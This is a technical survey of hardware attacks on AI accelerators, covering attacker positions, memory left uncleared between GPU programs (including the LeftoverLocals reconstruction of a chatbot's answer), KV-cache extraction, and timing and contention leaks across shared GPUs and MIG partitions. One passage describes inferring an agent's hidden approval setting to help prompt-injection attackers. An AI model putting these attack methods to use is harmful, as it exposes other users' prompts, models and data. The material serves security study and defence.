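# Hardware side channels, memory leaks and bit-flip attacks on AI accelerators

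## Where does a model sit in an accelerator, and who can attack it there?

Most AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), first designed for drawing images. Google makes its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and some clouds rent out FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure. While it computes, any such chip takes a measurable time, draws current and gives off radiation, and bits in its memory can occasionally flip. Attackers can use all of these effects. In a side-channel attack, they work out private data from the timing or physical effects of a computation. In a fault attack, they deliberately cause a hardware error to change a result or gain access. Sometimes they need neither, because another program can read data left in memory.

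Attackers target the model and the people who use it. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), which proposes scrambling a model's layout in memory, points out that for many AI companies the trained model is the whole product, and that a competitor with a copy could run it at negligible cost. These companies often run their models on someone else's hardware, alongside other customers. What an attacker can get depends on where the data is and which part of the machine the attacker controls.

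### The path of one request

NVIDIA's *Programming Model* calls the ordinary processor and its memory the host, and the GPU and its memory the device. When a company rents a GPU server to run a chatbot, the serving program copies the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from host memory to device memory before the first user arrives. The weights travel over PCIe, the standard bus between a processor and its add-in cards. As Jain and colleagues describe it, they then stay in device memory for as long as the service runs. The GPU reads them on every pass through the model and never modifies them. Someone intercepting the bus traffic at start-up could record the entire model.

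A user's prompt reaches the host over an encrypted connection. The host decrypts it, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends them to the GPU over PCIe, together with commands that start programs called kernels. The prompt is private, and the commands can be sensitive too, because the order and size of the kernels reflect the model's architecture (the number, type and width of its layers).

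Inside the GPU, data moves through progressively smaller and faster stores. NVIDIA's *CUDA Refresher* lists a level-2 (L2) cache that serves the whole chip, then a level-1 cache and a block of local memory in each compute unit, then the registers of each thread. NVIDIA calls the compute unit a streaming multiprocessor and its local memory "shared memory". Software decides what goes into local memory, while the hardware manages the caches. Registers are only logically private to a thread. On NVIDIA's H100, each compute unit has one 256 KB register file, which the hardware divides among the threads running there, according to Modular, a vendor of AI software. A TPU has a similar layout, with a matrix-multiplying core attached to a stack of fast memory, according to *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*.

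An A100 with 40 GB of device memory has only 40 MB of L2 cache, so a large model's weights have to be read from device memory again for each new token. An attacker who can observe that traffic sees the same data many times and can average out the noise.

The arithmetic units multiply weights by activations, the intermediate values that carry the prompt through the layers, and the results go back to the caches and device memory, where some of them stay. In each attention layer the model turns a token's vector $x_i$ into a query $q_i = x_iW_q$, a key $k_i = x_iW_k$ and a value $v_i = x_iW_v$, where the three $W$ are weight matrices. (Most current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position.) The model compares the new token's query with every earlier key, and the softmax of $q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key, determines how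 much of each value $v_j$ goes into the output. Earlier keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the server keeps them in a key-value (KV) cache. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) stress in *Shadow in the Cache* that the cache's entries match the tokens of the conversation one for one, and that servers almost always process, move and store it unencrypted. Anyone who obtains the KV cache therefore has the prompt and the answer so far, in a form that takes a little work to decode.

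Each pass produces an output token, which crosses PCIe back to the host. If the model is too large for one GPU, activations also travel between chips. For example, a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes 140 GB, while an H100 holds 80 GB. This traffic usually runs over NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs, within a rack, and over the cloud company's data-centre network between racks.

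### Memory rows, page tables and number formats

Device memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. The capacitors are arranged in rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to reach any bit in it. The charge leaks, so the memory controller keeps refreshing it. In GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory, the controller refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026, *GPUThor*). Opening one row very often between refreshes can disturb the charge in the rows beside it, which is the basis of the Rowhammer attack.

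Workstation cards such as NVIDIA's RTX A6000 typically use GDDR memory, which sits in separate chips on the circuit board. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 typically use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked inside the same package as the processor. A person with a probe can reach the wires between a GPU and its GDDR chips much more easily than the connections inside an HBM package.

Each program has its own set of addresses, which a page table maps to physical memory, so a program normally cannot address memory that belongs to another. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that on NVIDIA GPUs the driver writes the page tables, which are stored in device memory. The tables that keep programs apart therefore depend on the same fallible memory cells as the other data stored there. A separate unit, the IOMMU, protects the host by limiting which parts of host memory a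 device such as a GPU may access.

Error-correcting codes (ECC) store extra check bits beside the data. The usual scheme, SECDED, corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two. If three or more bits flip, the hardware may "correct" the block to a wrong value without reporting an error. On workstation GPUs, ECC appears to use one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues report that ECC reduces speed by up to 10% and available memory by 6%, and that two cloud providers rent out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

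The effect of a flipped bit on a weight depends on the number format. FP16 uses 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. The number 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110, and flipping the first of them turns it into 32,768. INT8 halves the memory a model needs by storing weights as eight-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127, with a separate scale factor to convert them back into approximate weights. Flipping the top bit of an INT8 weight moves it by 128 steps, half the range, but cannot push it outside that range.

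### Ways of sharing a GPU

The simplest arrangement is to rent out the whole device. The cloud's hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, assigns one or more entire GPUs to a single customer, and only the driver in that customer's virtual machine uses them. Nobody else computes on those GPUs at the same time, but the next customer gets the same hardware, so keeping customers' data separate depends on clearing the GPUs between rentals.

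Time slicing lets several programs take turns on one GPU. Each keeps its own page tables, and kernels of different programs never run at the same moment. *Berth* (2026) measured a default turn of about 2 milliseconds on an NVIDIA GPU. Because the programs use the same caches, local memory and registers one after another, a co-tenant (another customer or program on the same machine) could find data left behind by the other program or time how that program's work slows its own.

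NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs kernels from several programs at the same time, with shared caches and memory. This keeps the chip busier but isolates the programs less from each other. If one program causes a fatal GPU fault, every other program running at that moment fails too, which is why *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) calls MPS unsuitable for serving several users. Some container platforms use it for that anyway, according to *GPUBreach*.

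Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is the strictest way to divide one chip. It splits a GPU into as many as seven partitions, and *Flex-MIG* (2025) lists the resources dedicated to each: compute units, L2 cache and a slice of memory. However, *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) cites a finding that the partitions still share a last-level TLB, the small cache that holds recent page-table lookups. In the set-up that *PAGE404* (2026) attacks, each customer has a separate MIG partition and container, but all the containers share one GPU driver on the host.

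### What confidential computing promises

Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks. Confidential computing is meant to protect data in use as well, through hardware isolation and encryption that hold even against the machine's operator. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists three goals for NVIDIA's version: the host cannot read a customer's code and data, cannot alter them, and cannot get at them with basic physical tools such as a listening device on the PCIe bus.

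The customer's virtual machine runs on an Intel or AMD processor that encrypts its memory with keys the hypervisor never has. The GPU driver in that machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a session key and use it to encrypt everything that crosses PCIe. Before the customer sends anything, the hardware provides an attestation, a signed statement of what it is and what software it runs. The GPU accepts work only after the customer has checked the attestation.

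Data must become plaintext again inside the GPU because the arithmetic units cannot work on ciphertext. In ACM Queue, NVIDIA engineers describe a protected region of device memory where the GPU processes data at full speed. The H100 protects its HBM with access rules and does not encrypt the stored bits. Accounts of the newer Blackwell generation conflict. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) credits the B100 with encrypted HBM but could not test this, because no cloud offered the chip in confidential mode when the paper appeared. A year later, Jain and colleagues describe HBM on both generations as access-controlled plaintext. Their account looks more likely, since the Blackwell additions that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe concern NVLink and PCIe. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, whose memory chips sit outside the package, does encrypt traffic to them, according to NVIDIA's release notes.

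NVIDIA's promise does not cover denial of service, because an operator can always cut the power, or sophisticated physical attacks. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of opening the chip package to probe the HBM, and adds that this would quite likely destroy the chip. Deployment choices can further reduce what the promise covers. Luo and colleagues argue that fast serving systems deliberately move the large KV cache out of the protected area, so the operator can read it without an attack.

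### Four attacker positions

An unprivileged co-tenant can run programs on the same GPU or machine as the victim but has no administrator rights. The co-tenant may be a stranger who rented another share of the hardware. Jain and colleagues also include a customer who uses a different GPU connected to the same NVLink fabric as the victim's.

Untrusted code can do harm even on a machine with only one tenant. A downloaded tool with ordinary GPU access runs under the owner's account, and an attacker can use it to try to reach the owner's other data or take control of the whole computer. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues used such a program to gain full administrator rights with the IOMMU switched on.

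A malicious host operator controls the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the management tools. The operator could be a dishonest cloud employee or an intruder with the same powers. Without confidential computing, the operator can read weights and user data in plaintext, whatever protections the application has, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026). Gu and colleagues assume that even with confidential computing, the operator can watch and tamper with bus traffic, reflash the GPU's firmware and reassign GPUs between virtual machines.

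The last type of attacker has physical access and can put an interposer on a bus, hold an antenna near the chip or disturb its power supply. Cloud data centres make this hard for outsiders, but customers have physical access to a model inside a product they take home.

| Position | Attack families open to it | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged co-tenant | Uncleared memory; timing and contention; Rowhammer; on shared FPGAs, also power sensing and voltage faults | Other customers' architectures, prompts and outputs; weights if memory isolation breaks | Other customers' weights and results | Crash or forced reset of the shared GPU |
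| Untrusted code, one tenant | Uncleared memory; timing; power readings that software can query; Rowhammer | Data of the owner's other programs | Weights, results, control of the host | Crash of the machine |
| Malicious host operator | Direct memory reads, unless confidential computing blocks them; bus traffic and memory addresses; power telemetry; voltage and clock settings | Everything in plaintext without confidential computing; traffic patterns with it | Code, weights and data, where no check detects the change | Always at risk |
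| Person with physical access | Bus interposers; power and radiation measurements; voltage, clock and laser faults; opening the package | Weights, architecture and inputs | Results of single computations, stored weights | Always at risk |

The capabilities in different rows cannot always be combined. An operator can rent a virtual machine and act as a co-tenant, but under confidential computing the customer normally has the whole GPU, so no co-tenant shares that chip. Gu and colleagues note that most published attacks on caches and MIG partitions assume that attacker and victim both have direct access to one GPU, so the attacker would first have to break into the protected virtual machine.

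### Inferring a secret and reading it

An attacker can infer a secret from indirect traces or read it directly from the memory that holds it, and the two methods recover very different amounts of information. For example, researchers have extracted prompts both ways.

PromptPeek, an attack that *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) summarises, needs only the access of an ordinary user. Some servers reuse a stored KV cache when a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one. The attacker submits guesses, and the order in which the server answers them reveals whether a guess matched someone else's prompt. Luo and colleagues doubt that this works on modern servers, because these store the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, and a guess must match a whole block. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>80</sup> possible blocks.

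The attacker in this case is a service provider with a copy of the cache and the model's weights. At each position in turn, the attacker runs candidate tokens through its copy of the model and keeps the one whose key or value is closest to the cached entry. Recovering sixteen tokens takes at most 1.6 million trials.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to PromptPeek, because text is predictable, and an attacker who knows the standard opening of a medical form has to guess only the few tokens that vary. Luo and colleagues also rely on this predictability when they test the most likely tokens first. Inferring data still requires a good prior guess, many observations and some tolerance for error, while reading it directly returns the exact data, including anything nobody would have guessed.

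The gap is wider for weights. Traces of timing or traffic can reveal the number and size of layers, which is useful to a competitor, but not the billions of weight values. A raw copy of device memory contains all of them. The copy is unlabelled, but Jain and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because serving software stores weights in large contiguous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so an attacker can recover the layer boundaries from the bytes themselves. They are proposing a defence against this attack, which gives them a reason to stress the threat, but the regular layout is a fact about the software.

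The type of attack does not determine what the attacker gains. Rowhammer is a fault attack, yet in *GPUBreach* Lin and colleagues used it to corrupt a page table and then read a language model's weights from GPU memory. Defences do not fit these categories neatly either. Encrypting a bus hides the data crossing it but not the timing and size of the transfers. NVIDIA's confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters, because an observer could use them to infer what the chip is doing.

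## What can a program read from memory that another left uncleared?

When a program finishes with a piece of memory, its data stays there until something overwrites it. On an ordinary processor, the operating system fills memory with zeros before giving it to another program, so the new program can't read the old data. GPU memory has often lacked this protection. *CUDA Leaks* (Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani, 2013) traces the problem to the driver, which takes over the operating system's job once data reaches an NVIDIA GPU. NVIDIA kept the driver's source code closed, so outsiders could not check how well it isolated programs.

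Clearing memory takes time, and often no one is clearly responsible for doing it. The hardware or the driver could do it, or the programmer could add instructions to clear memory at the end of each kernel. In OpenCL, a common framework for programming GPUs, reading local memory before writing to it is undefined behaviour, which means programs are not supposed to do it, but the GPU does not check. People who build AI software can easily miss the problem because the relevant code is deep inside mathematical libraries.

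### Images and keys in global memory

Di Pietro and colleagues tested global memory, a GPU's main device memory, on two NVIDIA cards, a Tesla C2050 and a GeForce GT 640. One program wrote known numbers into four 64 KB arrays and exited. A second program then requested the same amount of memory, copied out the contents without writing anything to it, and recovered all the numbers. When it requested a different amount, it recovered only some of them.

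They also attacked a program that repeatedly encrypted the opening of the *Divine Comedy*. On average, 30% of attempts on the GT 640 and 12% on the C2050 recovered the text or part of the key. However, the attacking program already had the text and parts of the key, and only checked whether they appeared in memory. A real attacker would have to recognise a secret among gigabytes of unlabelled data.

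Lee, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Stealing Webpages Rendered on Your Browser by Exploiting GPU Vulnerabilities*, found that NVIDIA and AMD GPUs allocated memory without initialising it. They identified the web pages a victim had visited by comparing data left in GPU memory with samples collected in advance, but could not rebuild the pages themselves.

Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2017), in *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, recovered original images from Chrome, Adobe Reader, GIMP and Matlab. Their program filled the free memory with a constant value and waited for the amount of free memory to jump, a sign that another program had just released some. It then copied whatever had changed. Image data is recognisable because one byte in every four usually holds the pixel's transparency, which is nearly always 0 or 255. The program could also work out an image's width, since neighbouring rows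 look alike and the data repeats once per row. The method also worked between virtual machines, and Zhou and colleagues report that it can expose credit card numbers and emails.

Resetting a GPU between rentals may not clear its memory. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) describes a study in which data remained after a GPU reset, and only a hard reboot removed it.

Drivers now clear more memory, but not always on every code path. The Vulners database entry *CVE-2026-46229* describes a flaw in the Linux driver for AMD GPUs. The driver cleared newly allocated memory for graphics programs but not for programs using its separate compute interface, so remnants of old page tables could leak. *CVE-2024-36353* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes another AMD flaw, where insufficient clearing of global memory could let one program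 read data another left behind.

### Smaller stores inside the chip

On the cards Di Pietro and colleagues tested, NVIDIA's software cleared local memory when a program exited, but not when the GPU switched between the kernels of two running programs. An attacker's kernel that ran right after the victim's could read everything the victim had left there. The data came out in its original order because the GPU assigned work to its compute units in a fixed sequence.

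Registers can also leak data. Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024), in *Whispering Pixels*, found that Apple and Qualcomm GPUs did not clear registers after a kernel finished. On an NVIDIA RTX 2070, they could read only values that the earlier kernel had also written to memory. Those values were still useful to an attacker because common AI frameworks run each layer as a separate kernel and pass the results through memory. The attacker had to modify the GPU's machine code by hand because ordinary compilers did not generate reads of uninitialised registers.

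In one test, researchers ran a small image classifier once on a Qualcomm GPU and recovered 256 of the 576 values that one filter in its first layer produced. Parts of the input image were clearly visible in those values.

Pustelnik and colleagues also recovered text from GPT-2, an early language model with public weights, on the NVIDIA card. GPT-2 begins by adding a vector for each token to a vector for its position. Its 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions give about 51 million possible sums, which anyone with the weights can calculate. The researchers searched the leftover data for runs of 16 values that matched one of these sums. Each token took 22.5 seconds to identify, and they found no wrong or missing tokens. They argue that the attack would scale to the largest models, since all language models begin by turning tokens into vectors, but they tested it only on GPT-2.

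In a newer flaw, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0427* (2026), AMD's GPU firmware did not properly clean up shared registers, so one virtual machine could gain access to those another had used. The attacker needs administrator rights inside their own virtual machine, which cloud customers normally have.

### How LeftoverLocals works

The best-known leak of this kind is LeftoverLocals. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, lists it as CVE-2023-4969. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, tested for it with two programs that took turns on the same GPU, neither of which needed special privileges. One program, the writer, filled local memory with a known value, such as 123. The other, the listener, declared an array as large as local memory, wrote nothing to it and copied its contents to global memory, where the host could inspect them. If the listener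 reliably found the writer's value, the GPU was vulnerable.

| Maker of the GPU | Devices tested | What the listener found |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, third-generation iPad Air, MacBook Air with M2 | The writer's value |
| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT, RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G | The writer's value |
| Qualcomm | Phones with Snapdragon 8 Gen 2 and Snapdragon 835 | The writer's value |
| Arm | Galaxy Tab A, Pixel 6, Pixel 7 | Other non-zero data |
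| NVIDIA | GeForce RTX 4070 | Zeros |
| Intel | NUC mini-computer | Zeros |
| Imagination | Motorola phone | Zeros |

Arm's engineers reviewed the non-zero data and concluded that it did not come from another program. NVIDIA confirmed that the flaw did not affect its devices. Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest this may be because earlier researchers had already found leaks on its GPUs. The Imagination device tested showed no leak, but Google later observed the leak on other Imagination GPUs. A clean result on one device is therefore weak evidence about the rest of a maker's range. None of the devices in the table is a data-centre accelerator.

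### Rebuilding a chatbot's answer

Local memory is a good place to look for a model's data because of how GPUs multiply matrices. Each number in a matrix is used in many multiplications, and fetching it from global memory every time would be slow. A fast kernel therefore divides the matrices into small tiles, copies a tile of weights and a tile of inputs into local memory, and reuses them many times before loading the next ones. The last tiles remain in local memory after the kernel finishes.

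Sorensen and Khlaaf demonstrated this on the RX 7900 XT with WizardLM-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, running in the program llama.cpp. The card has 84 compute units, each with 64 KB of local memory, so the listener could copy about 5.5 MB each time it ran. They reported a leak of about 181 MB per query, which corresponds to one run of the listener for each of the model's 33 layers. This figure appears to be the card's total local memory multiplied by the number of layers, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a measure of useful data. It also covers only one pass through the model, and the attacker can listen again as the model generates each further token of the answer.

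The attacker first has to identify the model. Roughly half of the data leaked from each layer is weights, which adds up to about 80 MB of weights over the 33 layers. Sorensen and Khlaaf assume this is enough to recognise an openly available model, which the attacker can then download.

After that, the attacker needs only the input to the final layer. This layer calculates

$$z = Wh,$$

where $h$ is the vector that the earlier layers have produced, $W$ is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and $z$ contains a score for every possible next token. $W$ takes up about 128 MB, far too much for local memory, but the attacker already has it from the downloaded model. The secret part, $h$, is only about 4 KB. Every row of $W$ has to be multiplied by $h$, so a fast kernel keeps all of $h$ in local memory. In the demonstration, the attacker could nearly always find it by looking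 for 4 KB of numbers with zeros on either side. Multiplying it by $W$ then gave the next token, and repeating this for each pass gave the answer. (If a server picks randomly among likely tokens, the attacker would get the probabilities but not necessarily the token it picked.)

The recovered text contained errors. The listener repeated a token if it ran twice before the model generated the next one, and missed a token if it ran too late. Sometimes it decoded other data as $h$ and produced a junk token. Slightly corrupted copies of $h$ produced words with related meanings. In one example, "Facebook" appeared in a text that mentioned companies such as Google and Amazon. Sorensen and Khlaaf describe the result as accurate enough to reveal the answer, but they give no error rate.

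A more serious weakness of the demonstration is that Sorensen and Khlaaf modified the victim's software. The version of llama.cpp they used stored partial results of the multiplication in local memory, rather than $h$ itself. They replaced that part of the software with their own kernel, which follows the usual practice for fast GPU code. They believe a more complicated attack would work on the original software, but they did not carry it out. Their experiment shows convincingly that the hardware leaks, but it shows less about how easily someone could spy on an unmodified chatbot.

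### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to run code on the same GPU while the victim is using it. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the original disclosure by Trail of Bits, the security company where Sorensen and Khlaaf did this work, reports that the leak crossed the boundaries between users and between containers on shared Linux servers. The company thought that large clouds such as AWS and Azure were unlikely to share GPUs between customers, though it could not confirm this. On phones, a malicious app could not read leftover data from the background. It had to be open beside the victim's app, or the user had to switch quickly between them. Web pages could not read the data because WebGPU, the browser framework that gives them access to local memory, initialises that memory first.

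The attacker also has to know the model. A private model has no public copy of $W$ to multiply by $h$, so this method cannot recover the answer.

The leak is also too small to amount to stealing the model. Even at five bits per weight, a model with seven billion weights takes up more than 4 GB, so 80 MB is less than 2% of it. Listening for longer may not help much, since each kernel probably leaves behind the same final tiles of weights every time it runs. The activations, which contain the user's conversation, do change from one pass to the next.

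### Clearing memory at the right moment

The simplest fix for local memory is for each kernel to overwrite the memory it used with zeros before it ends. The programmer has to make sure that the compiler does not remove these writes, which it may do because the kernel never reads the zeros. Adding the writes to every kernel in a large library is also hard.

The driver can clear the memory instead, but it must do so before another program's kernel can run. Mesa, an open-source collection of graphics drivers, already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs, but it used a separate kernel. Trail of Bits point out that a listener could run between the victim's kernel and the clearing kernel.

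Di Pietro and colleagues found that clearing local memory within a kernel added 0.27 milliseconds on the C2050 and 1.66 milliseconds on the GT 640, both old cards. They considered this negligible, but a language model with one kernel for each of 33 layers would have lost between 9 and 55 milliseconds per token. The added delay must be lower on current hardware, since NVIDIA and Intel GPUs appear to clear local memory already. The time to clear global memory rose in proportion to the amount cleared. A model server that reserves most of its memory at start-up would incur most of that delay only once.

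Clearing registers is mainly the vendor's responsibility. Pustelnik and colleagues suggest that the GPU's firmware clear registers whenever it assigns them to a new kernel. Only the vendor can make this change, because GPUs typically reject firmware that the vendor has not signed.

Clearing GPU memory also leaves copies in host memory untouched. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested a server running Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, partly on a GPU. A snapshot of host memory taken right after a request contained nine marker strings that the researchers had planted in prompts. After two more requests, they could recover all sixteen strings planted by then. A co-tenant normally cannot take such a snapshot, but a malicious host operator can, unless confidential computing protects the server's memory.

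## What do timing and contention between shared workloads reveal?

Clearing memory stops a program from reading data that another program left behind, but the two can still slow each other down when they need the same part of the hardware at once. This is called contention. Attackers can measure it by timing their own work, without accessing the victim's data.

### From delays to a guess

An attacker who shares a link between two GPUs with a victim can tell when the victim is sending data, and roughly how much, by timing their own transfers. The attacker repeatedly copies a small packet across the link and times each copy. Each copy takes about the same time when the link is otherwise idle, but longer when the packet has to wait for the victim's data. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) tried this on NVLink and found that a transfer of just four bytes could delay the attacker's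 copy by more than 10%.

Attacks on caches use a slightly different method, called Prime+Probe. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, waits, and reads it back. A slow read means another program has pushed that data out. The method also works on a TLB, the cache of page-table lookups. Jin, Guo and Zhang used it for two attacks between virtual machines that shared an NVIDIA GPU.

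Two cooperating programs can turn the same delays into a covert channel. The sender uses the link to send a 1 and stays idle to send a 0, and the receiver works out the bits from its own timings. Zhang and colleagues sent 70.59 kilobits per second this way between two V100 GPUs on Google's cloud, with an error rate of 4.78%. An attacker spying on a victim would learn much less, because the victim is not trying to send a clear signal.

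An attacker needs examples to compare with a victim's delays in order to interpret them. Zhang and colleagues made 50 recordings of each of 18 programs, ten of which were neural networks in training. They summarised each stretch of 100 measurements with twelve statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. They used four-fifths of the recordings to train a classifier, a model that learns to match patterns to labels, and then tested whether it could identify the program behind each remaining recording.

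With two GPUs on Google's cloud, the best classifier reached an F1 score of 96.77% from timings alone. (The F1 score combines how often the classifier's guesses are right with how many cases of each label it finds.) With eight GPUs, the score fell to 73.41%, which is still a substantial leak, since random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. However, the classifier can only choose among the 18 programs it was trained on, so it mislabels any other program as one of them. The neural networks tested were small or old image models, and the GPUs (P100s and V100s) are several generations old.

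### Programs that take turns

The early attacks targeted programs on a single GPU. *Rendered Insecure* (2018) identified the websites a victim visited, tracked the victim's activity on them and inferred internal details of a neural network. *Leaky DNN* (2020) recovered the structure of a model in training from the effects of switching between programs. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) extended cache attacks to several GPUs. The attacker timed a remote GPU's cache over NVLink to learn the victim's memory access patterns, which can reveal features of a neural network's structure.

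Some of this work relied on the GPU's performance counters, which NVIDIA's drivers can now reserve for administrators. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses time slicing, in which workloads take turns on the GPU, and doesn't need counters or a particular cache or link. The attacker runs an empty loop that lasts slightly longer than one turn. The loop can't finish until the attacker's next turn, so its total running time includes the victim's turn in between. By repeating this, the attacker learns how long each of the victim's turns lasts.

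Kim and colleagues used these lengths to tell apart 20 image models during training, with an average F1 score of 94.40% across three generations of NVIDIA GPU. The score dropped to 85.87% when a fixed number of other programs ran on the same GPU, and to as low as 50.16% when that number varied a lot.

Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySniff*, applied the same method to an AI agent, a language model that can use tools to send messages or delete files. An agent's operator may give it hidden instructions either to ask for approval before a risky action or to go ahead without asking. Knowing which instruction an agent has helps attackers who plant malicious instructions in web pages and documents, because an agent that does not ask is a better target.

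The setting affects timing because it changes which parts of the model run. Fu and colleagues used a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and selects only a few of them for each token. The hidden instruction changes the activations of later tokens through the attention layers, so the model selects different experts. The software ran each selected expert as a separate piece of work, and different selections took different amounts of time.

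The two instructions had the same number of tokens, and the server had already cached them before the attacker began timing. The attacker had run the same task under both settings beforehand, and guessed the setting whose timings were closer to the victim's. Over 120 scenarios in which nobody had approved the action, the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two settings) was 94.17%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The attacker was still right 88.82% of the time on tasks where the agent made the same decision under both settings, so its behaviour would not have revealed the setting.

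The attacker had considerable help, however. They knew the model, both possible instructions, the exact task and the order of the requests, and no third program was using the GPU. The timing also slowed the victim noticeably. In a separate comparison, Fu and colleagues varied the pause between the attacker's measurements:

| Pause between measurements | Balanced accuracy | Victim's median time per request |
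|---|---|---|
| No attacker | – | 2.5 seconds |
| None (continuous) | 95.83% | 11.8 seconds |
| 1 millisecond | 93.75% | 7.5 seconds |
| 5 milliseconds | 62.50% | 3.8 seconds |

An operator would probably notice requests taking three times as long, and an attacker who slows down to avoid detection loses most of the information. The attack may also fail on common serving software. When Fu and colleagues profiled vLLM, a widely used server for language models, all 360 generation steps launched the same sequence of 216 kernels. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the attack times prompt processing, which they did not profile in vLLM.

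### Leaks across MIG partitions

MIG's partitions are meant to prevent these leaks, and they did block the attack on agents, since a timing program in a neighbouring partition did not detect the victim. But the partitions still share some parts of the chip. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes a covert channel between partitions through the shared last-level TLB, and two newer attacks use other gaps in the isolation.

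In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) tested the H100, which has second-generation MIG. They confirmed that a program in one partition cannot push another partition's data out of the L2 cache. However, launching a kernel triggers a memory barrier, which forces memory operations to happen in the right order. A barrier in one partition slows a certain type of read in another, so an attacker who keeps timing such reads can tell when the victim launches kernels.

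Different language models launch kernels in different patterns, so the attacker can identify the model. Processing the prompt also produces a different pattern from generating the answer, so the attacker can estimate how long each phase lasted and, from that, the number of input and output tokens. NVIDIA's documents describe MIG partitions as a supported unit for confidential computing, with cache attacks mitigated. Gu, Levine and colleagues could not test MIG with confidential computing because NVIDIA had not yet released the driver for it.

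*PAGE404* attacks NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, and the hardware counts how often it reads each region. When a region's count reaches 256, the driver moves the 64 KB page that the GPU read last into the GPU's own memory, where access is faster. The chip has only 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32, and all MIG partitions share them. If one program reads from enough different regions, it takes over the counter another program was using, and the other program's page does not move when it should. This gave a covert channel between partitions of 8,500 bits per second, with an error rate of 1.5%.

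The shared driver is a second source of leaks. When another customer starts a program or allocates memory, the driver takes longer to move the attacker's page. The researchers measured these delays while a victim in another partition ran one of 20 language models, and their best classifier identified the model with an F1 score of about 94%. A classifier trained on one provider's GH200 was less accurate on another provider's machine, where it identified the right model 72% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing.

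In that second test, the classifier used the burst of activity when the model loads. A commercial server may load its model once and run it for weeks, so the attacker would have to be watching when it loads. The estimate of prompt and answer length was off by only 4.6 tokens on average, but it relied on a pattern that appears when the victim's program shuts down. A server that stays running between requests probably would not produce that pattern. The researchers tested this estimate on just 20 prompts, processed one at a time by a model with one billion weights.

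NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. The first reason is fair for the results so far. The second does not rule out the attack, as the researchers note, because the attack works through the shared counters and driver and does not need a shared link.

### Customers on separate GPUs

Even a customer with a whole GPU may share other parts of the machine with other customers. On Google's cloud, Zhang and colleagues found that GPUs belonging to different virtual machines could be connected by an NVLink that neither customer was using. The researchers could not create contention on that link, but performance counters on the attacker's side reflected activity on the victim's GPU. They used these counters to identify which of 50 cartoon characters a victim was rendering, with an F1 score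 above 88%. NVIDIA's newer drivers can restrict access to the counters, but cloud customers can install their own drivers, so the attacker installed an older one.

In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that needs neither NVLink nor counters. The attacker, on one GPU, repeatedly timed reads from its own buffer in host memory while a victim on another GPU wrote to host memory through the same memory controller. Before a GPU can write to a page, the IOMMU has to look up whether and where it may write, which requires reading host memory if the answer is not cached. A victim that writes to many different pages therefore causes many lookups, which delay the attacker's reads.

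The evidence for this explanation is good, although Song and colleagues did not observe the lookups directly. At a constant 4 GB per second, writes caused a clear delay when spread over a large region but almost none when confined to a small one. The delay disappeared when they switched the IOMMU off and returned when they switched it back on. They could run this last test on only one of their three machines.

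Two cooperating programs could send 20 bits per second through this channel. One transmission of 512 bits arrived without errors, though repeats had error rates of 1% to 2%. At 100 bits per second, about 9% of the bits were wrong.

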